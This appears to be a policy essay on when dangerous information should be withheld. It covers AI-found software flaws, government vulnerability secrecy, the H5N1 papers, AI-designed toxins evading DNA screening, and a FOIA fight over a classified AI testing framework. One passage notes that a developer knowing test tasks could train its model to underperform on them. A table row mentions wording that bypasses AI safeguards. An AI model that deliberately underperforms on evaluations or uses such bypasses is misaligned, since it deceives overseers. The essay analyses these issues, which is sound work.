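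Older evidence suggests that outsiders rarely rediscover secret flaws. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders found about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws within a year. A 5% monthly chance is much higher, since it compounds to about 46% a year. But finding flaws and studying fixes have both become faster since AI models learned to do them. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that hackers can now use AI to build attacks on newly discovered flaws within minutes. Australia's cyber agency had previously seen most attacks within two weeks of a fix or a warning, and some within 48 hours, according to iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites*.

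Given these reports, the lower rows of the table are more realistic than the first. The reports weaken the case for withholding information after a fix, but the case for withholding it before then remains strong.

Many owners install fixes slowly and would still prefer details of flaws to be withheld for longer. In a European survey reported by Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems. The volume of fixes is part of the reason. Microsoft repaired more than 1,400 flaws in one batch in October 2026, according to Hackaday. Attackers also have to sort through these flaws, so a description that singles out the most useful one could still help them after the fix is public, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The same description also helps administrators decide which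 fixes to install first.

### How Anthropic handled the flaws its model found

Project Glasswing tested coordinated disclosure on an unusual scale. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for vulnerabilities. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more on June 2. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software, and anyone may read and reuse its code.

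Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source work on a dashboard, last updated on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
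| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers | 88 of the fixed flaws had one | 733 issued, with two for some flaws |

The candidates are only possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This figure somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic sent more than half of the reports, 3,225, to the maintainers without having the firms check them.

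About 12% of the reported flaws had a fix by November, twice the share in May. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check reports and write repairs. In May it had confirmed 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported, and some overloaded maintainers had asked it to slow down. Secrecy had a drawback during that delay, because maintainers could not repair a flaw they had not heard of, and an attacker with a similar model might have found it.

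Anthropic releases the details of a flaw in stages. Before reporting the flaw, it publishes only a date and a commitment that outsiders can later use to check the details. After reporting it, Anthropic adds its severity. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). By November, the public ledger had 7,349 entries.

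The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the early version in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found something "fishy" in the figures and said it was a big problem that the company refused to release details and asked for trust. Anthropic says that details would endanger users until the fixes are widely in place. That is a good reason to withhold details of a particular unrepaired flaw, but a weaker reason not to answer questions about the totals, such as how the company chose which candidates the firms would review, because the answers would not lead an attacker to any particular flaw.

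Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck tried to check the totals from outside and counted only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported this as the number of flaws the project had got fixed, but Anthropic's own total is 629. A likely explanation is that an entry shows its fix only after the disclosure period ends, while the total also includes newer fixes. If so, outsiders can look up the 217 one by one but must take Anthropic's word for the other 412.

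Anthropic labels a flaw a duplicate when it turns out to be the same as another of its own findings. The more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger are therefore poor evidence for Garrity's further inference that other people were finding the flaws first. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, partly because it had counted such cases twice.

He has a better argument about quality. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports from an Anthropic scanning service. They rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor, and had not yet assessed nine. One project is a small sample, and Anthropic's service had sent the reports without outside review. But a maintainer who reads about three rejected reports for every confirmed one has less time for serious flaws. Outsiders could not have learned how many reports were rejected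 if curl had kept them private.

Garrity traced 442 publicly numbered flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them, which he takes as a reason to doubt the company's warnings. Confidential reporting could also explain the low number, since attackers may have learned of most flaws only when a fix was ready. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing what would have happened if the flaws had been published immediately.

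Deadlines are easier to check. In June, VulnCheck found ten entries whose details were still unpublished after Anthropic's 90-day limit. Anthropic may have had good reasons to give those maintainers longer, but a deadline reassures outsiders only if whoever is withholding the details meets it or explains the delay.

Much less is public about the partners' results. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true effect is at least five times higher. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without telling anyone, which helps security but leaves outsiders unable to check the count.

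### Flaws the government keeps

A government that finds a flaw can keep it secret even from the maintainers and use it to spy on adversaries, an option most researchers do not have. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to keep a flaw secret.

An agency that learns of a flaw that isn't public submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA). The secretariat tells the other agencies, and each has five working days to say whether it has an interest in the flaw. If they disagree about what to do, a board decides. Its members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how useful it is for intelligence or policing, and how its discovery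 would affect American companies and relations with allies. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government tells the maker, normally within seven working days. If they keep it secret, the board reconsiders the decision every year.

The best-known failure began with a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for more than five years. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw after losing control of the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Users had had two months to install the fix, but many had not done so. They would have had much longer if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, though the agency would have lost the intelligence it gained by using the flaw.

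A government that keeps a flaw secret postpones the fix indefinitely and relies on nobody else finding it. The process gives agencies with defensive duties a vote, which is better than leaving the decision to the agency that wants to use the flaw. But outsiders can hardly judge the results. The intelligence director's office has disclosed that agencies revealed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten they had earlier decided to keep secret, but not how many they still held. Without that number, 39 could be nearly all the flaws the board considered or a small fraction of them.

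### GOLD EAGLE

Executive Order 14409 adds a program for sharing information about flaws with the people who can fix them. Section 2(d) of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks. The Treasury had to consult CISA and the NSA, among others. The administration launched the clearinghouse as GOLD EAGLE on July 14, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun to receive and rank reports.

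The clearinghouse is supposed to work roughly as follows. A company or researcher who has found flaws, probably with an AI model, submits them. Software removes duplicates and checks which reports look real. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the standard become cases in VINCE, the CISA reporting system. Analysts then coordinate with the maintainers, decide which fixes are most urgent, and help get them to the people who run the software. Participants are also meant to coordinate their searches so they do not all scan the same code. Participation is voluntary, and the program cannot force a company to fix a flaw.

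Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5 for Anthropic, told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse that validated and deduplicated reports before they reached maintainers would be valuable if the government did it well. It would help with the problem Anthropic and the curl maintainers have both had. But she doubted that the center at Carnegie Mellon University that handles the cases had enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the program and wanted the government to restore CISA's staff instead. By July, industry groups had already started several similar projects.

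Moussouris also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a "juicy target". Hackers could break into one database instead of a thousand projects. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data or which agency would run the program day to day. The administration also had not named the participating companies, as Cybersecurity Dive reported in July, although Anthropic had said it would take part.

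A company deciding whether to share a flaw would also want to know whether the NSA could use it before the maintainers repaired it. Under the 2017 rules, flaws that researchers report for rapid disclosure are exempt from the board's review. Officials could publicly confirm, without exposing any flaw, that this exemption covers reports to GOLD EAGLE. Companies also had a legal worry, because the law that protects them when they share such information was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

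The public could judge the clearinghouse without seeing any unrepaired flaws. It would need the number of reports received, the share that proved real, and the time from report to fix. Moussouris asked for a baseline measurement in August, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

### The bird flu papers

Biology has no equivalent of a quick software update, because vaccines take months or years to develop, test and distribute, and many pathogens have no vaccine. A journal that publishes a method for making a virus more dangerous cannot count on a fix being available later, which makes the decision to publish much harder.

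The hardest public case began in 2011, when two research teams sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those with a confirmed infection had died.

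In December 2011 a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. It had never recommended this for a paper. The board wanted officials to give the full text to scientists and health authorities who needed it. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

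Supporters of publication argued that health agencies could look for the same changes in wild viruses and get an early warning. Critics replied that agencies collected too few samples, and analyzed them too slowly, for this to help much. They also thought that even a small chance of a laboratory accident or an attack outweighed the benefit, because either could cause a pandemic.

The plan for partial disclosure failed largely for practical reasons. Nobody had a system for deciding which of the world's flu laboratories should receive the details, or for keeping hundreds of readers from passing them on. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in September 2011, so the general idea was already public. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, mostly flu researchers, favored publishing the papers in full after a delay.

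In March the advisory board examined revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revisions made clear that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board had also heard new evidence in private about the benefits of the work. Michael Osterholm, who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had given the board a one-sided set of speakers. The public could not judge his complaint fully, because part of the briefing was secret. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

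The Dutch government separately required Fouchier to get an export license before he sent his paper abroad. He applied under protest and received it in April. As with the order against Anthropic 14 years later, officials used export law to control information they could not easily restrict otherwise.

No attack followed, as far as anyone knows, but that is weak evidence that publication was safe, because a harm with a 1% chance of happening each year would probably not have happened yet. The case shows that officials need to set up a way to share details with selected readers before they need it. When the board asked for one, the papers were already written and the journals were waiting to publish them.

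Secrecy about a biological hazard can nevertheless end once a defence is known, much as secrecy about a software flaw can end once the flaw is repaired. In 2013 Californian researchers withheld the genetic sequence of an apparently new botulinum toxin because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked, and the sequence became public.

### AI-designed toxins and graded access

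A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2025 drew more directly on software security. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order against a list of dangerous sequences to avoid unknowingly supplying the material for a toxin. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues tested whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of known toxins that this screening would miss. Working only on computers, they generated more than 70,000 designs based on 72 dangerous proteins and gave them to the makers of four screening programs. Some programs missed many of the designs.

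The team treated this as an unrepaired flaw and privately told the programs' makers and other experts. Most of the makers improved their programs before the paper appeared. The improved programs caught on average about 97% of the designs that the researchers considered most likely to still work as toxins. Caution is still needed because the programs missed the other 3%, and because a DNA maker can use an old program or not check orders at all, much as a system owner can ignore a software update. Nobody made the toxins, so the researchers relied on computer predictions to judge which designs would work.

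The researchers published the overall results but kept the dangerous designs and some of the code out of the paper. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds that material in several tiers sorted by hazard. It checks who applicants are and what they plan to do before it gives them access. During the bird flu dispute, there was no working way to give the details to only some readers.

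This arrangement makes the 97% figure harder to challenge, because a critic has to apply to a gatekeeper, who might refuse her or take a long time to answer. But the gatekeeper is neither the company that ran the study nor a maker of the programs tested, so it has less reason to turn away someone looking for mistakes. The nonprofit could help outsiders further by publishing how many applications it rejected and why.

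### A trial that could be public, and declarations that are hard to check

Much of the argument about AI and biology is about novices, because many more people could produce a virus if a chatbot could guide an untrained person through the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices with such work in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five kinds of task that together resembled the production of a virus.

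In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. These rates represent only about four and five people, so the trial provides very little evidence about the full series. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 (a substantial benefit). The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

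The researchers could publish how they chose the participants, what each group was allowed to use, how many succeeded and how uncertain the estimates were. A reader could not learn how to make a virus from these details, but critics can use them to argue that the trial was too small. Developers could describe their own tests in the same way. The hazardous parts are the protocols, the exact questions and the models' answers.

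Developers' declarations about biological thresholds are usually harder to assess. In April 2025 OpenAI said its o3 model was close to the company's "High" level for biology but had not reached it. In July it treated another product, ChatGPT agent, as having reached that level. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic had similarly released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, though it did not claim that it had.

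A developer may say "We cannot rule it out" because its model is dangerous or because its test was poor. "The model has not crossed the threshold" is a stronger claim, since it requires a test sensitive enough to detect the ability in question. Two companies that make opposite declarations may both be right if one threshold is about helping novices and the other is about helping experts.

Results also depend on the type of test. In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, people using the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. Hong and colleagues found no clear effect on the full series of laboratory tasks. Both results can be right, because writing a good plan is a different skill from doing the laboratory work.

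The developer's interests affect how much an outsider should rely on an unexplained declaration. A company that says its model has not crossed a threshold can often release it sooner and with cheaper safeguards, so it should expect requests for evidence. A company that says its model has crossed the threshold takes on extra costs, which makes the statement somewhat more believable. But the statement also advertises a powerful model and may strengthen the case for rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Either company could publish the definition of the threshold, the number and background of the people tested, the comparison group and the overall scores.

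### A test for hazard claims

Someone who wants to withhold information because it is dangerous should be able to answer three questions. What would disclosure add to what an attacker can already find or do? How does secrecy hinder the people who could use the information for defense and the critics who want to check the holder's claims? What event or date will end the secrecy? The table gives rough answers for several kinds of information.

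| Information | What it adds for an attacker | What secrecy costs | When secrecy should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrepaired software flaw | Often a way into many systems | Owners cannot take temporary precautions | When a fix is out, or at a deadline |
| A flaw with a fix | Less, since attackers can study the fix | Owners may not know which fix is urgent; critics cannot check the finder's totals | Soon after the fix |
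| Wording that bypasses an AI model's safeguards | Access to whatever the safeguards block | Other developers cannot test their own models | When the affected developers have blocked it |
| A method for making a virus spread more easily | Possibly a great deal, for someone with the skill to use it | Researchers may miss a warning sign in wild viruses | Perhaps never, but with regular review |
| Toxin designs that evade screening | A way past one barrier among several | Makers of screening programs cannot improve them | Tier by tier, as the programs learn to catch the designs |
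| Design and overall results of a safety test | Usually very little | The public cannot judge a developer's declaration | At publication of the declaration |

The first question requires comparing the information with what is already available. Information that is frightening by itself may add nothing if a textbook or an older AI model already supplies it. Anthropic made this argument about the flaws described in Amazon's report on Fable 5, which it said weaker models could also find. But this comparison can miss the combined effect of many small additions, which together can make an attack much easier even if each adds little to what is already public. A biosecurity reviewer might therefore reasonably withhold a paper that collects scattered methods in one place.

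Answers to the second question are often incomplete because the people harmed by the secrecy do not know about the secret. A hospital network administrator cannot object to keeping a flaw secret if she has never heard of it. Someone has to speak for her, as agencies with defensive duties are supposed to do when the government considers keeping a flaw secret. The holder of the information can also reduce the harm by telling a few of the people who need it most, such as the software's maintainers.

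The third question is the easiest to answer in public, because a date or condition for disclosure reveals almost nothing about the danger. In June 2026, officials could have promised to describe the Fable 5 bypass once Anthropic had blocked it, and that promise would not have helped an attacker.

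## Classified tests and unpublished rules for releasing models

In the Fable 5 dispute, officials withheld the evidence behind a decision about two particular models. They can also keep secret the test they apply to models, and the rule for which models they test and what follows from the results. A driving test involves the same three things. The examiner's notes on one driver are evidence, the route is part of the test, and the rule sets out who needs a license and what counts as failing. An examiner may have good reason to hide the route until the day of the test, so that learners can't practice it, but it would be hard to justify hiding who needs a license.

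By the fall of 2026 the US government was keeping all three from the public. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, made the test classified, and the White House then refused to publish the framework that contains many of the rules.

### Why a secret rule is harder to defend than secret evidence

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagined a king named Rex who wrote a legal code and used it to decide his subjects' cases, but kept it a state secret. His subjects resented this because they had no way to know what rules to follow. An AI developer that does not know which abilities will bring its model under review is in a similar position. It cannot plan a release date or decide whether an ability is worth the delay a review would cause.

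When a judge reads classified evidence in private, she can compare it with a public rule, and outsiders can see which rule she applied. If the rule is also secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two similar companies alike. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit over the framework, makes a similar point: "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." Congress likewise cannot amend or repeal a rule it has not read.

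The reasons for secrecy are also usually weaker for rules than for evidence, because evidence may expose a spy or an unrepaired software flaw and a general rule seldom does. The best argument for hiding a rule is that people would use it to avoid scrutiny. If a tax agency announced that it audits only deductions above $10,000, many people would claim $9,900. Similarly, a developer that knew the government's test tasks could train its model to do badly on them. That is a reason to hide the tasks, but officials could still publish the general standard, for example that they review any model that can break into a well-defended network by itself.

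Officials can also create a secret rule by interpreting a public law in secret. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. From 2006 a court that meets in private accepted that nearly all Americans' phone records were relevant. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that the government had a secret interpretation of the law, but he could not say what it was. The public learned of it from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not allow the government to collect the records in bulk. The government could have published its interpretation without naming any suspects, and someone might have corrected the mistake years earlier.

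### The doctrine against secret law

FOIA requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies even if no one requests them. If an agency fails to publish a rule that it was required to publish in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, it may not use the rule against anyone who had no actual notice of it. Agencies must also make available their final opinions and the policies they have adopted.

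These duties are the basis of the doctrine against secret law, which courts have mostly developed in disputes over Exemption 5. That exemption protects, among other things, advice that officials receive before a decision. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the retailer Sears asked for memos in which lawyers at the federal labor board explained whether to bring cases. The Supreme Court ordered the board to release memos explaining why it would not bring cases, because these settled the matter and so showed the law the board actually applied. The board could withhold memos recommending that it bring a case, because the dispute would continue.

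An agency cannot avoid the doctrine by calling its rules informal. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the department wanted to withhold its lawyers' advice to the auditors who enforced fuel price controls. It said the advice was not binding, but the auditors treated it as precedent, and a federal appeals court ordered its release.

A 2013 case, *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State*, is closer to the present one. The government claimed that presidential privilege covered an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had issued and officials had circulated widely. Judge Ellen Huvelle ordered its release and criticized the government's position as a defense of governing by secret law. Her decision does not bind other judges.

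Under the doctrine, an agency can still withhold a legal opinion that it received but never adopted as its policy, as a federal appeals court held in 2014 about advice to the FBI. The doctrine also does not override Exemption 1, so an agency can keep a properly classified rule secret even if the rule works as law.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Under section 3(a) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, several departments had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order does not separately classify the threshold, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is classified too. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate",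 which leaves the choice to them.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the order covers a model, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, whose testing center has the most experience with unreleased models, helps design the process, but the director does not have to consult it before deciding. The order does not require anyone to give the developer reasons, and it has no appeal procedure.

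Section 3(b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". An earlier version had a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Under the framework, officials get access first, then selected organizations, then the public. The order sets no time limit on the stage when only trusted partners have access.

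The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order says early access is meant to promote secure innovation and better protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing among organizations that want it. Elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Early access may be worth a great deal to a company whose competitors do not have it, so the criteria matter to more than just the developers.

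Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that "this section" does not authorize any mandatory license or permit for releasing a model. That limits the framework but not the government's other powers, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 3(c) did not help Anthropic because the department was not relying on the order for its authority.

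Finally, under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause. A developer that disagreed with the NSA director would therefore have to rely on another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge final decisions by federal agencies. The government could reply that joining a voluntary framework binds nobody, so there is no final decision to challenge.

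### How voluntary the framework has been

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework by its deadline. Axios reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Three of the companies under review therefore helped shape rules that most of their competitors could not read. Officials went through the text with industry on August 4. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, which also included Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

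The public knows about the framework's contents mainly from unnamed people whom officials had briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and are closed-source, meaning their developers do not publish them for others to run. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, which involves officials from several parts of the administration, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

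The framework reportedly excludes open models, which anyone can download, and does not restrict them after release. This is a major policy choice because a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall an open one. Officials may have good reasons for it, such as wanting to help American open models compete with Chinese ones or doubting that they could control open models at all. Publishing the exclusion would let people debate whether it is wise, without revealing an intelligence source or a test task.

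In late June, before the framework was complete, officials approved access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 customer by customer, an early example of how such a process could work. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), citing CNBC, says OpenAI agreed to limit its forthcoming models to partners vetted by the government. OpenAI did so at the government's request, without any public order.

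OpenAI would not have broken any known law by refusing. But it agreed about two weeks after Commerce forced a competitor's products offline, and it had reason to think the same could happen to its own. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that participation may become close to mandatory because a company that stays out risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI, and it may have had its own reasons for a cautious release, such as the risk that customers would misuse the models. A record of what officials asked for, and anything they said about the consequences of refusing, would help show how free OpenAI's choice was.

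The word "voluntary" also describes only the developer's position. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June needed approval from officials who did not publish their reasons, under criteria that the company could not read.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sent requests to four agencies on August 7: the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had issued the Fable 5 order. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the program. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The complaint expressly excluded the classified benchmarks and thresholds from the records it sought.

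FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to speed up an urgent request. ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and OSTP asked Protect Democracy to deliver its request another way. The other two agencies did not acknowledge the requests within the ten days, according to the group's memorandum. Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

Protect Democracy asked the court for an early order because new models were passing through the review every few weeks. Its proposed order would have required all releasable records and a Vaughn index by September 30. Courts occasionally grant such orders. In 2006, one ordered the Justice Department to speed up its handling of records about the legal basis for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on the wiretapping. Such an order makes an agency answer sooner but does not settle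 which documents it may withhold.

The first records arrived in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages from OSTP with nearly everything redacted. Marcus learned almost nothing from them except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which the group narrowed its request to the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programs.

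On October 30 ONCD replied for all four agencies, withholding 30 records, totaling 60 pages, in full. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The refusal may not have broken that agreement. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, had told Marcus that she expected to agree on a production schedule, and a schedule requires an agency to answer by a certain date but not to release anything.

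In the documents it reviewed, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claimed exemptions by November 6, and none seems to have been reported since.

### What an outsider can learn from the index

The Vaughn index describes three kinds of record, according to Bot Mutiny.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed | What an outsider can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | A text existed by the deadline, and its title does not call it a draft |
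| Draft executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | 5 | Officials discussed legal authority with government lawyers before Trump signed the order |
| 28 emails and letters to AI developers, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | Officials cleared partners repeatedly, starting before the framework was complete |

Exemption 5 looks like the weakest of the three claims. An official had said that the framework was complete, and the government had gone through it with companies, so it is hard to describe as advice before a decision. The government also claims presidential privilege over some of the records. It recently used the same privilege to withhold a memo in which Pam Bondi, then attorney general, explained why President Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. In *Trump administration invokes executive privilege* (2026), a White House official told the Los Angeles Times that such memos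 are protected because cabinet secretaries write them to advise the president. That reasoning applies less well to a framework for companies to follow than to Bondi's memo.

The government did not claim Exemption 5 for its messages to developers, presumably because those messages had left the government. Officials had discussed the framework with the same industry, but they may have shown companies only a summary or a different version. That would make the Exemption 5 claim for the July 31 text more consistent. The index does not show what the companies saw.

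Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires an agency to withhold, and the government relies here on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects information about cyber threats and defenses that others share with the government. A company's description of a software flaw would clearly qualify, but it is less obvious how a framework written by officials would. The Department of Justice keeps a list of statutes that courts have considered under Exemption 3 and notes that courts have occasionally disagreed about the same statute.

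Exemption 1 is the hardest claim to defeat, because judges usually accept an agency's prediction of harm. According to the government's letter, disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". Yet on August 3 a White House official, asked about the framework, had said that the government would not broadcast things just because they were unclassified. At least three explanations could reconcile these positions. The official may have been speaking loosely about a document that was already classified. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow even after a FOIA request if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. Or only some passages may be classified, in which case the agency should release the rest unless it cannot reasonably separate the two.

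According to the letter, the agencies could not release any part separately. This is hard to believe for the title, which they have already disclosed, or for the exclusion of open models, which has been in the news since August. But a news report based on unnamed sources does not count as an official disclosure, so the leak does not oblige the government to confirm the exclusion.

The draft order is the easiest record to justify withholding, because drafts show what officials considered before they decided, and lawyers advise more frankly in private. But the draft is also the government's answer to the request for the legal authority behind the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the four agencies seem to have found no final document that explains that authority. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advised on the draft, might have one, but the department is not a defendant. The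 final order refers only to "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute for the framework.

The 28 partner messages, which officials sent over exactly 12 weeks, identify partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first dates from June 25, more than a month before the framework's date, so officials must have been using other criteria, or none in writing. The dates fit the approvals for GPT-5.6. One message is a letter from the Commerce Department, which might be the June 26 letter that exempted some partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Both links are guesses, because the index does not name the developers or the models.

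The government claims Exemption 4 for the partner lists because, it says, they come from confidential customer lists. It also has a plausible security argument, since a hacker who knew which hospital or laboratory had an unreleased model might attack that institution to reach the model. Both arguments support withholding names, at least until the model is public, but not the criteria for approval or the number of organizations that officials turned down.

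If the case reaches a ruling, the government will have to justify each claim. A judge reviews an agency's refusal afresh and the agency must defend it, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explained in an unrelated case. The framework is seven pages, so a judge could easily read it in private and decide which sentences, if any, would endanger national security.

### What Congress has seen

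Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that Congress had not seen the framework by September either. Officials might have briefed a few members in secret, but the order does not require them to. Hickok points out that the order includes no unclassified summary for Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs on Congress's behalf. In July the Congressional Research Service told members that the order left the term "covered frontier model" undefined and suggested that they consider how many other details it left open.

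Members nevertheless had to vote on a law that supports part of the program. The 2015 cybersecurity act protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information, and a senior official said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In August the Senate voted to extend the act's protections to December 11, while the House passed a funding bill with no extension. The complaint argues that members could not sensibly decide how long to extend the protections without knowing what companies were sharing and on what terms.

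In the administration's defense, secrecy about testing did not begin with this order. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements giving the Commerce Department access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. Developers may also be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust officials to protect its details. A large collection of such details would attract spies, which justifies strict rules about who may see them. But publishing the rules would not give spies the details, and it could reassure developers that are unsure whether to take part.

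El-Mallawany worries most about abuse, and told Marcus that leaving the criteria to a few powerful people is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The public record does not show that officials have favored anyone. But without published criteria, a rejected company has no standard to cite if it thinks officials treated it unfairly, and honest officials cannot easily prove that they treated it fairly.

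On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

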